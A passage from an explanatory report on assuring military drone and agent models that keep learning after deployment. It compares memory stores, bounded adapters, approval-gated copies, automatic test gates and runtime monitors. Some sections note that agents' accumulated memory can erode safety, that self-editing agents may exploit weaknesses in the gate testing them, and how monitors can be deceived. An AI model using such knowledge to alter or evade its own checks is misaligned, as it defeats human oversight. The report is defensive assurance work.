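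Notes kept by a language model are harder to limit, because one note can affect any later answer. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that accumulated memory alone can make an agent less safe. In one scenario, the agent's safety held steady and then collapsed at round 60, so a trial of 50 rounds would have missed the collapse. A headquarters that wants its model to remember things should therefore have a person approve each note.

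### Small trainable add-ons with limits

Engineers can also freeze most of a model and train only a final layer or an adapter. Keeping the trained part small doesn't by itself protect earlier skills. Singh and colleagues trained robot-control models in five simulated environments in turn. With LoRA, a widely used kind of adapter, 34.7% of earlier tasks lost more than five points in success rate, compared with 2.1% with capsules. They didn't repeat this test on the physical robots. An add-on therefore needs a limit on where its weights can go.

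Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute a lowest and highest value for each weight, so that every combination of weights within these ranges meets the requirement. To check the ranges, they calculate bounds on the scores that any such combination could give each test image. An optimisation procedure then tries to widen the ranges while keeping the worst case acceptable. In service, the software resets any weight that leaves its range to the nearest limit.

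The two-weight model from earlier sections, which reports objects that score above 0.5, shows the benefit and the drawback of limits. Suppose the weight for boxiness can't fall below 0.51 and the weight for heat can't fall below 0. Any weights within these limits make the model report both a cold truck (boxiness 1, heat 0) and a truck with its engine running (boxiness 1, heat 1). The two heated decoys that taught the model without limits to miss a running truck push the weights only to 0.51 and 0.06, and the truck scores 0.57. But the model can't learn to ignore the heated shed (boxiness 1, heat 0.5). The shed's score is always the average of the two trucks' scores, so if both trucks score above 0.5, the shed does too.

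A box also helps with the problem of 300 trials spread over 300 versions. Testers can count an image as a success only if every setting in the box finds the vehicle. If they test 300 images that weren't used to choose the box and all succeed, then by the rule of three, every setting has a failure rate below about 1%. The result still applies if the model changes daily within the box, as long as the conditions match those in the images.

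So far, researchers have tested this only on small problems. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used handwritten digits, small photographs, and single trainable layers on top of frozen language models. In one digit test, a model confined to its box reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers shaped the box with sample data for the later task, but a force would rarely have such data for an enemy's next disguise. The calculated bounds also loosen as networks get deeper, so the early layers may end up almost frozen anyway.

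Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, applied the idea to a program that chooses actions. In the game Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes. The researchers trained it on one lake, adapted it to another, and tested it on the first again, with ten training runs for each method:

| Method | Safe choices in dangerous squares | Safe trips across the first lake |
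|---|---|---|
| Unlimited retraining | 88% | 10% |
| Holding important weights nearly still | 94% | 60% |
| Staying inside the certified box | 100% | 100% |

All three methods learned the second lake perfectly. The first row shows that averages can mislead, since an agent that chose safely in 88% of dangerous squares still fell into a hole on most trips. The proof covers only the first lake and requires a rule that identifies the unsafe actions in every possible situation. Such a rule is easy to write for a grid of 16 squares, but nobody can write one for a drone over a forest.

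A force that uses such limits should log how often the software pushes weights back within them. Frequent corrections suggest that the field data conflict with the behaviour testers assessed.

### A learning copy that waits for approval

A drone can carry a second copy of its model that learns from field data while the assessed copy stays in service. The learning copy doesn't control anything until someone tests and approves it, so the weights in use are always a fixed version. The main difference from ordinary retraining is that the data don't have to leave the drone.

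*Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023), by US Navy engineers, describes an early version intended for tracking on aircraft carrier decks. The design uses several small networks, each with a stable set of weights and a learning set. The learning set can replace the stable set if it meets the performance standards and the stable set either fails them or performs worse. A human supervisor must also approve the replacement, but a single setting turns this requirement off.

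The engineers tested the design on tiny images of rotated digits, far from military conditions. A network trained on digits turned by up to 10 degrees classified 100% correctly at 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% at 90 to 120 degrees. When they then rotated the incoming digits step by step, retraining made no significant difference if the digits changed quickly but considerably extended the useful range if they changed slowly. The reported steps were 10 degrees in the fast trials and 5 to 20 degrees in the slow ones, so it isn't clear that speed explains the difference. The engineers ran each set of trials only three times, and they deferred the component meant to certify future behaviour to later work.

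Judging the learning copy is harder because live data comes without correct answers. Goodman and colleagues note that the system therefore can't measure its accuracy on that data, so they used substitutes such as the gap between the scores of its two most likely answers. Their design also updates the training data with images that the system has labelled confidently. With this design, the overconfident Air Force targeting program described earlier would have trained itself mostly on wrong labels. The person approving a new copy therefore needs independently labelled images. Before a change takes effect, comparing the two copies' reports can also reveal that the learning copy has learned something wrong.

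### Retraining on the device behind an automatic gate

If an automatic test replaces the human approver, a drone can update itself without radio contact. The drone trains a candidate model, runs it on stored test images, and installs it if it passes. Repeated attempts make it more likely that a bad candidate will pass by luck, as happens when developers try many versions on one test.

An error budget limits this risk by making each test stricter than the last. With a total budget α, attempt k might get

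αₖ = α / (k(k + 1))

These shares never add up to more than α, however many attempts there are. If α is 5%, showing that the drone's failure rate is below 1% takes about 370 error-free images on the first attempt, 770 on the tenth and 980 on the thirtieth. Someone has to collect and label these images, though storing them is easy.

The gate itself must stay frozen. *SGM* (2025) keeps the evaluator, access to the test data and the budget record in a protected layer that candidates can't rewrite. A force should hash and sign that layer as it would a frozen model.

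*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses an error budget for language-model agents that edit their own settings, such as how many steps they may take. It offers no proof that its combined method is safe, partly because the agent proposes the edits and may exploit weaknesses in the test. According to the paper, the gate that tests the edits may also refuse them indefinitely, which would leave a force with a frozen model and the extra work of testing.

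Another approach is to judge a gate by its record. *BRIDGE* (2026) does this with clinical data, counting how many accepted updates turn out to be false improvements when tested on a separate, locked set. If a gate had accepted 60 independent updates and none was false, the rule of three would put its rate of false improvements below about 5%. *BRIDGE* claims no guarantee for any single deployment, and a good record with hospital data or old battlefield images would be weak evidence of how a gate would perform on data that an enemy has prepared.

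The gate can't detect a fault that its test images don't cover. If the images include no ambulances, the gate may let through a model that reports every ambulance as a military truck. The first sign would be a change in the drone's reports just after an update, so the drone must log when it installs each update.

### Free learning under a monitor

Runtime assurance lets a system learn without restriction but limits its actions. Its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, combines a capable but unverified controller, a simple verified one, and a monitor that switches control between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers safely on critical equipment.

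Suppose a learning model steers a quadcopter that must not cross a border. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 4 metres per second squared, the aircraft needs v²/2a = 50 metres to stop. If the monitor takes half a second to react, the aircraft travels another 10 metres, so the monitor must start handing over control at least 60 metres before the border to a simple controller that only has to stop the aircraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the simple controller needn't match the learning model's abilities. The calculation doesn't depend on the learning model's weights, so testers can assess the monitor and the simple controller once and leave the model free to change.

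Monitors also make mistakes. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) cites earlier work that assigns a monitor its own miss rate, false-alarm rate and delay. The paper then considers an attacker who corrupts the monitor's measurements. An enemy who broadcasts false navigation signals might cause the monitor to wrongly place the border a kilometre away.

The monitor's miss rate matters more as the model gets worse. Suppose the model heads for the border once in 100 flight hours and the monitor misses 1% of these approaches. The aircraft then crosses about once in 10,000 hours. If learning makes the approaches 100 times as common, the aircraft crosses about once in 100 hours with the same monitor. Anisimov and colleagues warn that runtime overrides can hide forgetting, so the force should count how often the simple controller takes over.

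This design suits flying much better than recognising vehicles. A simple, verified monitor can reject the label "truck" for an object that appears to be 40 metres long, but it can't tell a tractor from a tank. If it could, the force wouldn't need the learned model. A second neural network could check the first, but *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which extends the architecture to perception, warns that redundant learned components can share the same faults. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that existing filters mainly protect the vehicle, for example from collisions, and don't check whether it can still complete its mission. A drone could therefore pass such checks by flying home safely, even if it had missed every launcher.

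### The case for learning in the field

Supporters of in-service learning argue that some systems can't wait for a new model. Singh and colleagues write that data from dangerous missions are scarce and often classified, that communication links fail, and that retraining in a laboratory may be too slow or impossible. Goodman and colleagues add that conditions in service necessarily differ from those in training. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that fully revalidating an updated model can cost too much, take too long or require data that are no longer available.

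The case for letting a system learn in service is strong for an underwater drone that works alone for two weeks. If its model fails on the second day, the rest of the mission may be wasted. The case is much weaker for a reconnaissance drone that lands every evening, because the crew can load a model that others have retrained and tested.

A monitor guards only against failures that it can recognise. When the two-weight model learned from decoys to miss running trucks, the drone stayed within its speed limit and crossed no border, but it reported fewer vehicles, as it would over empty country. For models that identify targets, a force that needs learning aboard should therefore prefer a limited store or a copy that needs approval before use. It should keep free learning for functions with a safe fallback.

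### What an approving authority should ask for

The authority should first ask how much the system gains from learning in service, compared with a frozen model that the force retrains at its normal pace. Singh and colleagues didn't test each robot in the new situations with saving switched off, so their results can't separate the benefit of learning from that of the rest of the robot's design.

For any of these designs, the developer should supply:

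- a list of everything that learning can change, with tests showing that the rest stays fixed
- results from at least 300 simulated periods of service, each as long as the longest planned deployment, with decoys and false corrections in many of them
- the share of deliberately harmful lessons or updates that got past the safeguards
- a log from which investigators can rebuild the system as it was at any moment
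- a tested way to return to the assessed state, and the name of the person who can order it

Each design also needs evidence of its own:

| Design | Further evidence | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Writable store | How often wrong entries get in, and how many outputs one entry can change | Nobody has measured the rate of wrong entries |
| Add-on with limits | A bound that covers every permitted setting, checked on new images | Testers have checked only a few settings |
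| Learning copy | A comparison with the working copy on independently labelled images | Approval relies on the copy's own confidence |
| Automatic gate | An error budget, and results for each serious type of error | The learning system can alter the gate or its test data |
| Monitor and fallback | Miss rate, false-alarm rate and delay, including with falsified sensor data | No safe fallback exists for the function |

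An authority that can't get all this evidence could still approve a narrower version. For example, the drone could learn during a flight and erase what it learned on landing, while the crew saves the recordings for retraining. Each simulated period of service would then last only one flight, so running 300 of them would be feasible, and a bad lesson would not carry over to the next flight.
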